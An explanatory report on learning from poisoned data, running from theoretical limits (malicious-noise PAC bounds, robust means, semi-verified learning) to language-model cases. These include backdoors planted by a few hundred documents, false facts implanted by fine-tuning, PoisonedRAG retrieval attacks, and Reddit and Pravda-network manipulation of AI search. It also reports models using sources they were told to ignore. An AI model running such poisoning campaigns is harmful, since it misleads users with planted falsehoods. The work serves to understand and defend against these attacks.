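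The proof compares two possible worlds. Suppose a learner must predict which birds migrate, and 95% of honest sightings are of sparrows, which do not. The other 5% are of a rare finch, which migrates in world A but not in world B. The learner receives 21,000 labelled sightings. An attacker controls 1,000 of them, or 4.8%, and the other 20,000 are correctly labelled sightings of 19,000 sparrows and 1,000 finches. The attacker's sightings are all of finches, with the wrong label. In both worlds, the learner sees 19,000 sparrows labelled as staying, 1,000 finches labelled as migrating and 1,000 finches labelled as staying.

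The data are the same in both worlds, so the learner draws the same conclusion in both, and in one of them it will be wrong about every finch, an error rate of 5%. Collecting ten times as many sightings doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. A better algorithm or a faster computer doesn't help either. The argument still holds if the attacker controls more than 4.8% of the sightings, because the attacker can submit correct sightings with the surplus. It requires only that two of the possible rules agree on some examples and disagree on others.

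A learner could toss a coin for each finch and be wrong only half the time. This is probably why *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the limit as 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is 9.1% for a 5% error target. Either way, the tolerable share of malicious data is roughly proportional to the error the learner can accept, so a developer who wants a tenth of the error can tolerate only about a tenth of the malicious share.

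Kearns and Li also showed that a learner can get fairly close to this limit. If the malicious share is below ε/4 and there are enough examples, any rule with nearly the fewest possible disagreements with the data will meet the target. Finding such a rule is difficult, because an exhaustive search may take impossibly long. Their general method for making an ordinary fast algorithm tolerate malicious examples works only up to a share of about log(s)/s, where s is the number of clean examples the algorithm needs. If s is 10,000, that is 0.09%. At that rate, about one in every 10,000 batches of 10,000 examples contains no malicious examples, so a learner that tries enough batches will come across one. Researchers have since found fast algorithms that tolerate more, but only for particular kinds of rule and distribution.

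Learning also requires more examples as the malicious share nears the limit of ε/(1 + ε). According to *Sample Efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise*, when the share is below that limit by a margin Δ, the learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures how rich the set of possible rules is. Halving Δ quadruples the first term and doubles the second.

The limit is lower still for a learner that sees only positive examples. For rules of the form "yes if all of these features are present", chosen from n possible features, Kearns and Li proved that the tolerable share of false examples is below ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error rate. With 101 features and a 5% target, the share must be below 0.05%, about a hundredth of the limit for a learner that sees both positive and negative examples.

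### Averages, medians and filters

Statisticians have worked since the 1960s on the related problem of estimating an average when some of the numbers are false. If 99 thermometers read 18°C and one reads 10,018°C, the average is 118°C. A single false reading can move the average as far as the attacker likes. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is still 18°C.

False readings do move the median a little. Suppose honest readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C, and an attacker supplies ten of 100 readings, all far too high. The median is then the 50th lowest of the 90 honest readings instead of the 45th, which raises the estimate by about 0.14°C. The shift is the same whether the false readings are ten degrees too high or a million.

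More data will not remove this last error, for much the same reason as in the finch example. Two bell curves with slightly different averages overlap almost completely, and an attacker can add false data where they differ until the two mixtures look identical. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) use this argument in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* to show that every method must sometimes be wrong by an amount proportional to the share of data that is false.

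Learners receive text and pictures as long lists of numbers, and the median works badly on such data. Suppose each item has 10,000 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a learner takes the median of each measurement separately. An attacker who controls 10% of the data can shift every median by 0.14, which puts the estimate 0.14 × √10,000 = 14 from the true centre. Throwing out distant points doesn't solve the problem, because small deviations in 10,000 measurements add up, and a typical honest point is itself about 100 from the centre. The attacker can place all the false points 100 away in a single direction, where they are no farther out than typical honest points but still move the average by 10.

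Filtering works because a learner does not have to find every false point. If the false points lie in random directions, their effects largely cancel out. They move the average only if they lie in the same direction, which spreads the data out in that direction. If a share ε of the points is false, moving the average by δ requires those points to lie an average of about δ/ε from the true average. This adds roughly δ²/ε to the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in that direction. In the example, δ is 10 and ε is 0.1, so the attack adds about 1,000 to a variance that should be 1.

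The procedure in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) computes the average of the points and their covariance matrix, a table of how the measurements vary together. It uses the matrix to find the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance in that direction is close to what genuine data would have, the average is safe to use. Otherwise, the procedure removes points that lie suspiciously far out in that direction and starts again. It removes some genuine points too, but the method ensures that it removes more false ones.

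According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the error of this kind of method does not grow with the number of measurements. For honest data with tails like those of a bell curve and a known variance, the error is on the order of ε√log(1/ε). With 10% false data, that is 0.15 times some constant, compared with 14 for the separate medians. An older method by the statistician John Tukey was similarly accurate but took too long to compute in high dimensions. The first fast methods appeared only in 2016.

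All of this depends on knowing roughly what honest data look like. Suppose 1% of households own most of a country's wealth, and an attacker can replace 1% of the responses to a wealth survey. The attacker can replace all the rich households' responses with ordinary ones. The survey's average wealth is then far too low, and no filter can detect the attack, because a country without rich households would have produced the same responses.

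### When most of the data is false

The median and the filter both need an honest majority. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied what a learner can do when only a share α of the data is honest, possibly far less than half. If exactly half is honest, the attacker can copy the shape of the honest data and shift it. The learner then receives two clouds of points with the same shape and cannot tell which is real, so any single answer it gives may be completely wrong.

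A learner that cannot tell which of two clouds of data is honest can still give two answers, one for each cloud, and be sure that one of them is good. Charikar and colleagues build on this idea, which they call list-decodable learning. The learner succeeds if it returns at most m candidate answers, at least one of which is within a stated error of the truth. This is possible because false data cannot move the answer far if they resemble the honest data, and if they differ a lot, they form a separate group for which the learner can return another candidate.

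Suppose a company has 200,000 product reviews, each turned into 10,000 numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and wants to find the centre of the 20,000 that come from real customers. An attacker who writes the other 180,000 can make nine false groups of the same size and shape as the real one, each around a different centre. The company then needs at least ten candidates to be sure that one is near the true centre. The theorem guarantees a list of at most 20, one of which is within about 8C of the true centre, where C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. By comparison, a typical genuine review is about 100 from the centre. The list can be as short as ten if the company accepts about three times the error.

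The company now needs some reviews that it knows to be real. Charikar and colleagues expect a number on the order of log m to be enough to choose among m candidates. To see why so few can be enough, suppose the unspecified constant is 1 and a bad candidate lies 40 away from a good one. The company draws a line between the two and checks where a verified review falls along it. The review may be 100 from the true centre overall, but that distance is spread over 10,000 directions, so along this line the review is typically off by only about 1. The midpoint between the candidates is at least 12 from the true centre, so a single review almost always falls on the good candidate's side. Candidates that are close together are harder to separate, but choosing the wrong one matters less.

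More candidates mean more comparisons and more chances of a fluke, but the risk of a fluke falls exponentially with the number of verified points. The number of verified points required therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 20 candidates to 400 only doubles it.

A learner can also make up for a lack of verified points by producing a longer list of candidate answers. Suppose three verified points would be enough to solve a problem, but the learner has none. It can draw three points at random from the untrusted data. If 10% of that data is honest, all three points will be honest in about one draw in 1,000. Solving the problem for each of a few thousand draws therefore gives a list that very probably contains a good answer.

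### What a trusted set has to be

In what Charikar and colleagues call the semi-verified model, the learner observes n data points. An unknown subset of αn points comes from p\*, the distribution of interest, and the remaining (1 − α)n are arbitrary. The learner also observes k verified points guaranteed to come from p\*, where k is much smaller than n.

The guarantee requires the verified points to be a random sample from p\*, as well as correct. If the company verifies 20 reviews by calling customers in one city, all 20 may be genuine and accurate, but they could still lead it to pick a false group that resembles that city's customers better than the real group does.

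The guarantee also doesn't require the verified points to be true. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of a market researcher who wants to know what full-time students like and has a large survey that didn't record who was a student. The researcher hires a few students to rate some products, and their ratings are the verified points. These ratings show which part of the survey reflects students' tastes, not whether the products are good. Similarly, a trusted set that records what experts believe will lead the learner to the experts' beliefs, including their mistakes. The learner can learn what is true only if someone has checked the points against the world, which is an assumption of the model.

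A small trusted set is also an attractive target, because an attacker who replaces one point in a set of four makes a quarter of it false. The method in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) compares two candidates using the average position of the verified points, so one far outlier among them could decide every comparison. Using a median instead would help only if most of the trusted points were still good.

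### Later results on small trusted sets

Meister and Valiant worked out how few honest contributors are enough in a simple case where each reviewer rates r random items as good or bad. For r = 10 there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of ratings. If more than 1 in 1,024 reviewers is honest and accurate, then for any ten items the correct pattern will appear more often than 1 time in 1,024, whatever the other reviewers do. Some other pattern must then appear less often than that, and the learner can rule it out. Doing this for every set of ten items leaves only a few broadly different ways to rate the whole catalogue, and the learner can use verified ratings to choose among them. If only 1 in 1,024 reviewers or fewer is honest, the others can make every pattern equally common, and the data then contain no information. If honest reviewers get 10% of their ratings wrong, the limit rises to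 1 in 357.

This result is remarkable but far from practical. It requires on the order of nʳ reviewers, where n is the number of items. For 1,000 items and r = 10, that is 10³⁰ reviewers. With r = 2, about a million would be enough, but more than a quarter of them would have to be honest. Meister and Valiant call the number of verified ratings constant because it does not depend on the size of the catalogue, but it does grow with r. In their fast algorithm it grows as 2²ʳ, which is over a million for r = 10. A slower method needs a number that grows only in proportion to r.

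Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, studied how to learn from examples labeled by hired workers when most of the workers may be hostile. An honest majority can also be wrong. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that the capital of Pennsylvania is Philadelphia, when it is Harrisburg. Their method asks several workers about each example and uses a trusted expert sparingly. Suppose 20% of workers are honest and never make mistakes. If more than 80% agree on a label, at least one of them is honest, so the label is right. If fewer agree, the learner asks the expert and dismisses everyone who was wrong. That group contains at least a fifth of the workers, whichever label is right.

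The number of questions to the expert does not grow with the size of the task, even when 80% of the workers are hostile. Zeng and Shen also allow honest workers to make occasional mistakes, but their proof requires an error rate below α/16, where α is the fraction of workers who are honest. If a fifth are honest, the limit is 1.25%, and few labelling projects could count on workers being that accurate. The attackers can corrupt only the labels, because the developer chooses the examples.

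Chen and colleagues found that a learner can make its best candidate arbitrarily accurate by returning a longer list. For bell-curve data with a standard deviation of 1, an error of ε requires about exp(log²(1/α)/ε²) candidates, up to a constant in the exponent, and they proved that a shorter list is not always enough. With 10% honest data and the constant taken as 1, an error of 1 requires about 200 candidates, and an error of 0.5 requires more than a billion. The number of verified points needed to choose from the list grows much more slowly, from about 5 to about 85, because it scales with the logarithm of the list's length divided by ε². If each data point contains 10,000 measurements, estimating the centre to within 1 from verified points alone would take about 10,000 verified points.

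The fast algorithm needs fewer verified points but many more untrusted ones. The number of untrusted points it needs grows exponentially with the length of the list, so even 200 candidates would require more data than anybody could collect. Chen and colleagues note that another 2025 paper, which shares one author with theirs, posed the best achievable rates for semi-verified learning as an open question.

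### What carries over to language models

The two-worlds argument applies to any learner, including a language model, because it doesn't depend on how the learner works. If two states of the world would produce the same training data, no amount of training on those data will reveal which is real. A similar argument limits what a model can learn from rewards. The positive results apply less well to language models, because they need assumptions that web text does not satisfy.

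One such assumption is that honest data come from a single, well-behaved distribution. A filter looks for a direction in which the data vary too much, but a few thousand honest pages in Welsh would also make an English corpus vary more in one direction. A developer who filtered strictly might remove the Welsh and keep poison that resembled ordinary English. The theorem of Charikar and colleagues also requires a bowl-shaped loss (the score that training is meant to reduce), which a large neural network does not have. They point out that even for a simple linear classifier, their main bound is too weak to be informative, since a classifier that ignores its input already satisfies it.

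A more serious limitation is that these theorems concern average error. Kearns and Li explain that a learner may "ignore" examples that are extremely unlikely to appear, because they contribute almost nothing to the error rate. But a backdoor depends on such rare inputs. If its trigger appears in one request in a million, the backdoor adds only 0.0001% to the error rate. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) notes that the classic work covers attackers who want to raise the overall error rate, not those who want errors on particular inputs.

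If a developer sets ε to one in a million to try to extend the guarantee to rare inputs, the tolerable share of malicious data also falls to about one in a million. In a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. They made up about 1.6 of every million training tokens, which exceeds that share. If the trigger never occurs in honest data, the guarantee doesn't cover it at any positive ε. Some methods, however, give guarantees for individual inputs, for instance by training separate models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote.

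A trusted set has the same weakness when a developer uses it to choose among candidate models. With a thousand verified requests, drawn at random from ordinary use, the developer can reliably pick the best of several models that clearly differ in accuracy. But if the trigger appears in one request in a million, there is only a 0.1% chance that at least one of the thousand contains it. The developer would need about three million verified requests for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

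The theory is more useful for false statements about obscure subjects. Here α is the honest share of the text on that subject, not of the whole corpus. Suppose 40 honest pages discuss a minor drug, and a manufacturer publishes 60 that deny a side effect. The corpus may be 99.99% honest, but α for this question is 40%. If the false pages are written as well as the honest ones, nothing in the text shows which are right, and believing the more common version would give the wrong answer. One reliable page about the drug could settle the question if the learner had some reason to trust that page more than the others. A large trusted set of medical pages that never mentions the drug would help only if it showed the learner which publishers to believe.

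## Whether language models believe reliable sources more

A model that reads 60 false pages about a drug and 40 accurate ones could still answer correctly if it gave more weight to publishers with a good record. Ordinary training doesn't directly reward this, because it scores only how well the model predicts the text. But a model might learn to do so anyway, because a good encyclopedia helps it predict a lot of other text, while a crank's claims are of little use beyond predicting the crank's other posts.

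A tendency to believe reliable sources more could affect both which claims a model learns in training and which retrieved document it follows when it answers a question. Researchers have tested these two effects separately. In both cases, "believing" a claim means only that the model answers and acts as if the claim were true.

### Tags with a track record

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model believes reliable sources more during training, using sources with no prior reputation. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". They then fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions and answers about the aliases (such as "What did xyz do? Queen") and on separate definitions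 stating whom each alias stood for. Each definition began with one of two random six-character tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the other never did, so a definition might identify abc as Socrates when the answers about abc described somebody else.

In a second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the same model on definitions of new aliases for new people, using both tags but no questions. All of these definitions were correct. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when they had been defined under the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the model had learned to predict the text of both sets of definitions equally well, so the first stage had changed how much it learned from definitions with each tag. They call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned something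 about how to learn without a procedure designed to teach it that.

The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs, and larger when the models were asked directly for the name behind an alias. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in other families of language model, in a small model trained from scratch and in an image classifier.

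The researchers also wrote some of the second-stage definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. On the direct question about names, the model did better with these than with definitions under the reliable tag. If it had learned to trust the reliable tag, its results with the unknown tag should have fallen between those with the other two. The experiment may therefore be better evidence that models learn to discount a bad source than that they learn to favour a good one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain the result, which did not appear when they trained on both stages together.

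Another variation, with imperfect tags, is more worrying for security. In it, 95% of definitions under the good tag were right and 95% of those under the bad tag were wrong. The model absorbed the rare false definitions under the good tag more than the rare true ones under the bad tag, even though the answers in its training data contradicted the false ones. An attacker could presumably exploit this by publishing accurate material for a long time and then adding a few lies.

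Nobody has fully explained the effect. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. After the first stage, the push from a definition under the reliable tag was closer in direction to the push from questions about that alias than it was for a definition under the unreliable tag, so learning the reliable definition would also improve the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment before the model had trained on the new definitions, but they do not know what produces it. The effect faded when they trained on larger batches of examples, which fits one theory of where the alignment comes from, but the model's general performance fell too. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) proposes that the model in effect infers a source's reliability because that hypothesis best explains the earlier data. All this evidence comes from artificial datasets, in which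 a tag was a far clearer sign of reliability than anything on the web.

### Implanted facts and the signs of credibility

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, looked at more natural signs of credibility, such as the people and institutions named in a document. They mainly wanted to find out how deeply a model can come to believe something false. For each of 24 false facts, they had another model write 40,000 documents that assumed it was true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture.

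One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that has only memorised the sentence will repeat it when someone asks about cakes. To see whether the belief went deeper, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To see whether the belief held up when challenged, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a passage, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Finally, they used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to see whether the model represented the false fact the way it represents true ones.

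Most of the implanted beliefs survived these tests. The model sometimes defended them in debate by citing details from the invented documents. In a separate test, making a reasoning model think longer before answering had almost no effect. Putting the false fact in the model's instructions also led it to use the fact in related tasks, but it often gave the fact up when challenged.

Implanting worked least well for false facts that contradicted basic science or history. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law would use that law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Invented recent events were much easier to implant. A stricter kind of probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, detected most of the false facts. It missed all of those about events after the model's original training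 data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. The probability that the original model gave to a false answer was a fairly good predictor of how well implanting would work. A model's existing knowledge therefore gives it some protection, but the least on new or obscure subjects, where an attacker has the most freedom anyway.

The apparent credibility of the documents made little difference. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the whole set with well-known people and institutions, then with fictional ones, then with none, and the model believed the false fact about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Close agreement among the documents and direct statements of the claim strengthened the belief much more than apparent credibility did.

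This result is compatible with the experiment with tags, because the two tested different things. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, one tag predicted the answers and the other didn't, so the model had a reason to tell sources apart. In the credibility test of Slocum and colleagues, all the new documents about a fact agreed, and the signs of credibility changed for the whole set at once, so the model never had to choose between a respected institute and an unknown blogger. The test leaves open whether credibility would settle such a conflict, but it does show that an attacker who can supply thousands of consistent documents has little need to forge famous names.

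Consistency also mattered in a study of models trained on contradictory answers with no source labels. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with the right solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would give the right solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When all the errors followed one false rule, models of every size gave the right solution between 43.5% and 48.8%. These figures fell below 50% mostly because the wrong solutions were shorter.

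A more common measure would have made the 86-million-parameter model look much better, since it preferred the right solution to the particular random error in its training data in 87.4% of pairs. But the model spread its remaining probability over many possible errors, so each one had little. Krestnikov also found one kind of false rule that did slightly worse than the truth, and could not explain why. Apart from that exception, training filtered out some scattered mistakes but almost none of the systematic ones. Poisoning is usually systematic, because the attacker wants the model to learn one particular thing.

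### Labelling sources in pretraining

Developers could help by telling the model where each training document came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces this idea to CTRL, a 2019 model whose developers began each document with a code for its source, such as the web domain. Users could then choose a code to steer the style of the output.

Recent experiments have found that such labels can speed up training. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that saw each document's web address did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model after 100 billion. Labels for topic and educational quality made no noticeable difference, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores do help if they are fine-grained enough. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that, in artificial languages, models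 trained with labels did better on long prompts but worse on short ones, which gave them little evidence for working out the kind of text.

These results concern how fast a model learns in general. An address helps to predict a page's subject, style and layout, which could speed up learning without making the model give less weight to false claims from unreliable sites. To test whether a model believes reliable sources more, researchers would have to put conflicting claims under different addresses and see which ones it learned. An address is also a weak sign of reliability when someone is trying to deceive, because anyone who buys an expired domain also gets any reputation a model has learned to attach to its address.

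Marking a statement as false is a more direct label, but it may not work well either. In a small side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with the words "is" and "is not". A model that fully understood these words should have learned nothing about who an alias was from a sentence saying who it was not. When asked directly for the name, the model did better after "is" statements than after "is not" statements. It showed no such advantage on questions about facts such as the country where the person lived.

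A developer can, on the other hand, train a model to believe almost anything that carries a certain label. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, did this for use in safety tests. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about thousands of invented facts. Each document came after its fact, which was enclosed in a special tag. They also included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They then put facts the model had never seen in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated such a fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The belief was weaker when a user pushed back. Anyone else who could write inside such a tag could also make the model believe false claims, so the developer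 would have to control who can use it.

### Which document a model follows

The retrieved documents a model reads often contradict each other. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open models from four families resolve such conflicts. The researchers built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, organisations and places, so the models could not rely on what they already knew. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible.

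The researchers first measured how likely a model was to choose each version when neither table had a source. They then added sources and measured the change. If a model has a 50% chance of choosing a version without sources and a 60% chance when a government agency backs it against a social media user, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. They presented every pair in both orders, since models also tend to favour whichever version is in a particular position.

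Overall, the models ranked government sources first and newspapers second, followed by named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

Repetition overturned this ranking. Schuster and colleagues showed the models one table from a government agency and two identical tables from the same social media user. The second copy added no evidence, but every model preferred the social media user's version. The average shift was 30.0 points, almost as much as the 33.9 points when the two copies came from different users. When the researchers named two different users above a single table, so that two people agreed but the text appeared only once, the shift was just 6.2 points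 and the models still preferred the government's version. The models evidently responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned one of the smallest models, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer to a conflict whether or not a table was repeated. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, in conflicts between a government source and a table with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one small model and tidy tables. Retrieved web pages repeat each other in different words, and some of that repetition is real agreement.

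A preference for governments over strangers is also fairly crude. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested a finer distinction, between more and less reliable news sites. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a particular news site had given a different figure, often a false one, and asked again. If the models weighed sources well, their answers should have moved further toward the site's figure when the site was rated more reliable by an index that combines several expert ratings.

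The models barely believed reliable sites more than unreliable ones. For each model, the more reliable of two sites produced the larger change 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when it saw a wrong one.

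When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate the sites, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert index, so the models had some ability to tell which sites were good. When a model rated the site before reconsidering its answer, its changes matched its ratings more closely, though still far from perfectly. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had found a similar gap between judging sources and using them, with generated documents in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, forums and fan fiction. All the models they tested could identify the better sources. But when the only relevant document was untrustworthy and the models were told to ignore such documents, every model still used it more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost always. Models that reason before answering did better, particularly when they also had a good source to compare with the bad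 one.

Language models may follow a source even when told explicitly that it is worthless. In one experiment in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions with four options after reading which option a predictor had picked and how often it was right. The pick carries no information if the predictor is right 25% of the time, and the model should rule that option out if the predictor is right 0% of the time. Both models moved substantially towards the pick in both cases.

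### Planting pages for a model to find

Attackers can exploit these habits without changing the training data. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program picks a few passages that resemble the user's question, and the model answers from them. A planted passage therefore has to resemble the question closely enough to be picked, and then has to lead the model to the attacker's answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that planting five passages per question in a collection of millions could make the model give the attacker's chosen answer to about 90% of the questions. The search program returned only five passages, so the planted ones could be all the model read. Better judgement about sources would help little in that case, because the model would have no good source to prefer.

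Attackers on the open web have to compete with genuine pages, unless they invent the subject. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article on a personal website about tech reporters who excel at eating hot dogs, citing a made-up championship as evidence. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app was repeating the claims. This was almost certainly an attack on retrieval rather than on training data, since companies don't retrain their models overnight. Southern's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (2026) describes a more systematic attempt, in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect, which suggests that the method works best where there is little else to find.

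Companies have a commercial reason to do the same. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that sellers of peptides, which some people take hoping to improve their health, were spamming a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to reach chatbots. According to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, researchers could steer AI agents towards spam and scams fairly consistently with short snippets of text, even in a single comment. Planted comments on a well-known site with mostly honest users benefit from the site's reputation.

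The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and similar material in many languages. Hardly anybody reads them, so some researchers suspect that they are meant for AI systems. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and found that they repeated the claims in about 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that four chatbots repeated false claims in only 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, often with a warning.

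The difference comes at least partly from the questions. NewsGuard put each claim in three ways: neutrally, in a leading question, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Its figure is therefore closer to how often a chatbot fails when a user steers it towards a false claim, and neither study estimates how often ordinary users see one. Alyukov and colleagues also dispute the cause. They found that Pravda sites came up mainly where reliable coverage was scarce, which they call a data void, and they blame this lack of information more than successful manipulation. The cause affects the remedy, because publishing reliable pages on neglected subjects would fill the gaps. But the distinction may not matter much to a user who gets a false answer, and an attacker could look for such gaps on purpose.

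In 2026, people who dislike AI began planting falsehoods as a protest. The Reddit group r/poisonai started in January and had about 45,000 subscribers when Tom's Guide published *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* (2026). Members post absurd stories, hoping AI systems will take them as fact. In June, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summaries told users as fact that Donald Trump had died of rabies. One of the posts behind the story, quoted in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), said Trump caught it from a bite by Vice President JD Vance, who had supposedly died at the age of 205. A person reading the post would see at once that it was a joke, and Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the posts obvious satire.

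AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer also had Vance dying of rabies and repeated invented details about the politician Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The answer cited a false article from "WKNA49", which sounds like a local television station, and an unrelated report from ABC News. The ABC report was presumably genuine, and a reader who saw ABC's name under the answer could easily have thought that the report supported the claim. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" its tool, and fixed the result.

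This shows that such a campaign can affect search for a while. There is much less reason to think it can damage future models through their training data, which is the movement's larger aim according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. Thousands of unrelated jokes resemble Krestnikov's random errors, and many contradict things a model has already learned well. A smaller group that repeated one plausible claim in consistent documents would probably do more harm.

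### Looking reliable and being reliable

Most of the signs of reliability in these experiments are easy to copy. A newspaper's name, a technical style and a large number of followers may correlate with accuracy when nobody is cheating, but none of them verifies what the source has said. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds that models that read both images and text have also learned to give some news brands more credence than others, and warns that someone could use a brand's identity to make false content more believable. Proof that a page came from the brand would stop simple imitation, but it would not prevent the brand's own errors.

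A trust label that a developer adds can also be unrelated to a source's reliability. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) gave fact-checking models evidence labeled as high or low trust, then swapped the labels without changing the evidence or the source names. The models' confidence nearly always shifted in the expected direction, which is reasonable. But some of their verdicts also changed, so an attacker who could alter only the labels could change some of a model's verdicts.

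A record of past statements checked against the facts is better evidence. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which models learned to adjust their trust in other models according to their record of earlier answers. However, Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that a site may be reliable about drugs and useless about films, and they know of no large collection of ratings that rates each source by subject. A good record also does little to show whether a source is waiting for the right moment to lie.

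*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested how much the quality of reliability scores matters when an AI agent stores conflicting statements. One method updated the agent's beliefs by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to more reliable statements. When every statement had the same reliability score, this method scored 67.1 out of 100, worse than keeping only the latest statement, which scored 73.5. When the reliability scores reflected how trustworthy each source was, the Bayesian method scored 100 and keeping only the latest statement scored 74.3.

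Real systems seldom have such scores, so the same work estimated them from the wording. Phrases such as "I think" lowered a statement's score, and words such as "confirmed" and "definitely" raised it. This method also scored 100 on a test with statements of differing reliability, while a capable language model that read all the statements in order scored 83. The method depends on speakers hedging when they are unsure, but someone planting a false statement would write that it was confirmed.

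## What signatures, hashes and provenance records prove about data

Digital signatures and related tools let people check where data came from and whether anyone has changed it, without trusting whoever passed it on. Forging a newspaper's signature is much harder than imitating its style or calling a statement confirmed, because signing requires a secret number that only the newspaper holds. The strength of these tools depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve, and in 2026 AI systems made some of those problems easier.

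### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short number, called the file's hash. SHA-256, the most common such function, returns 32 bytes whether the file is a one-line note or a film. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows how to find a second file that matches a given hash except by guessing, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ tries. Someone who has the right hash can therefore be practically certain that a matching file is the original. The hash doesn't show who wrote the file or whether its contents are accurate, and it is useless if an attacker could have replaced both the file and the hash.

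An attacker who writes the original file has an easier task, because they can prepare a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash, submit the harmless one, and swap them later. Finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ tries with SHA-256, which is still infeasible, but an ordinary computer can do it with MD5, an older function. Outsiders who publish web pages write the original files, so a dataset that lists MD5 hashes is less well protected than it looks.

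A digital signature also identifies the signer. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to publish. A signing program uses the private key and the document's hash to produce a signature. A verifying program uses the public key and the document to check the signature, then accepts or rejects it.

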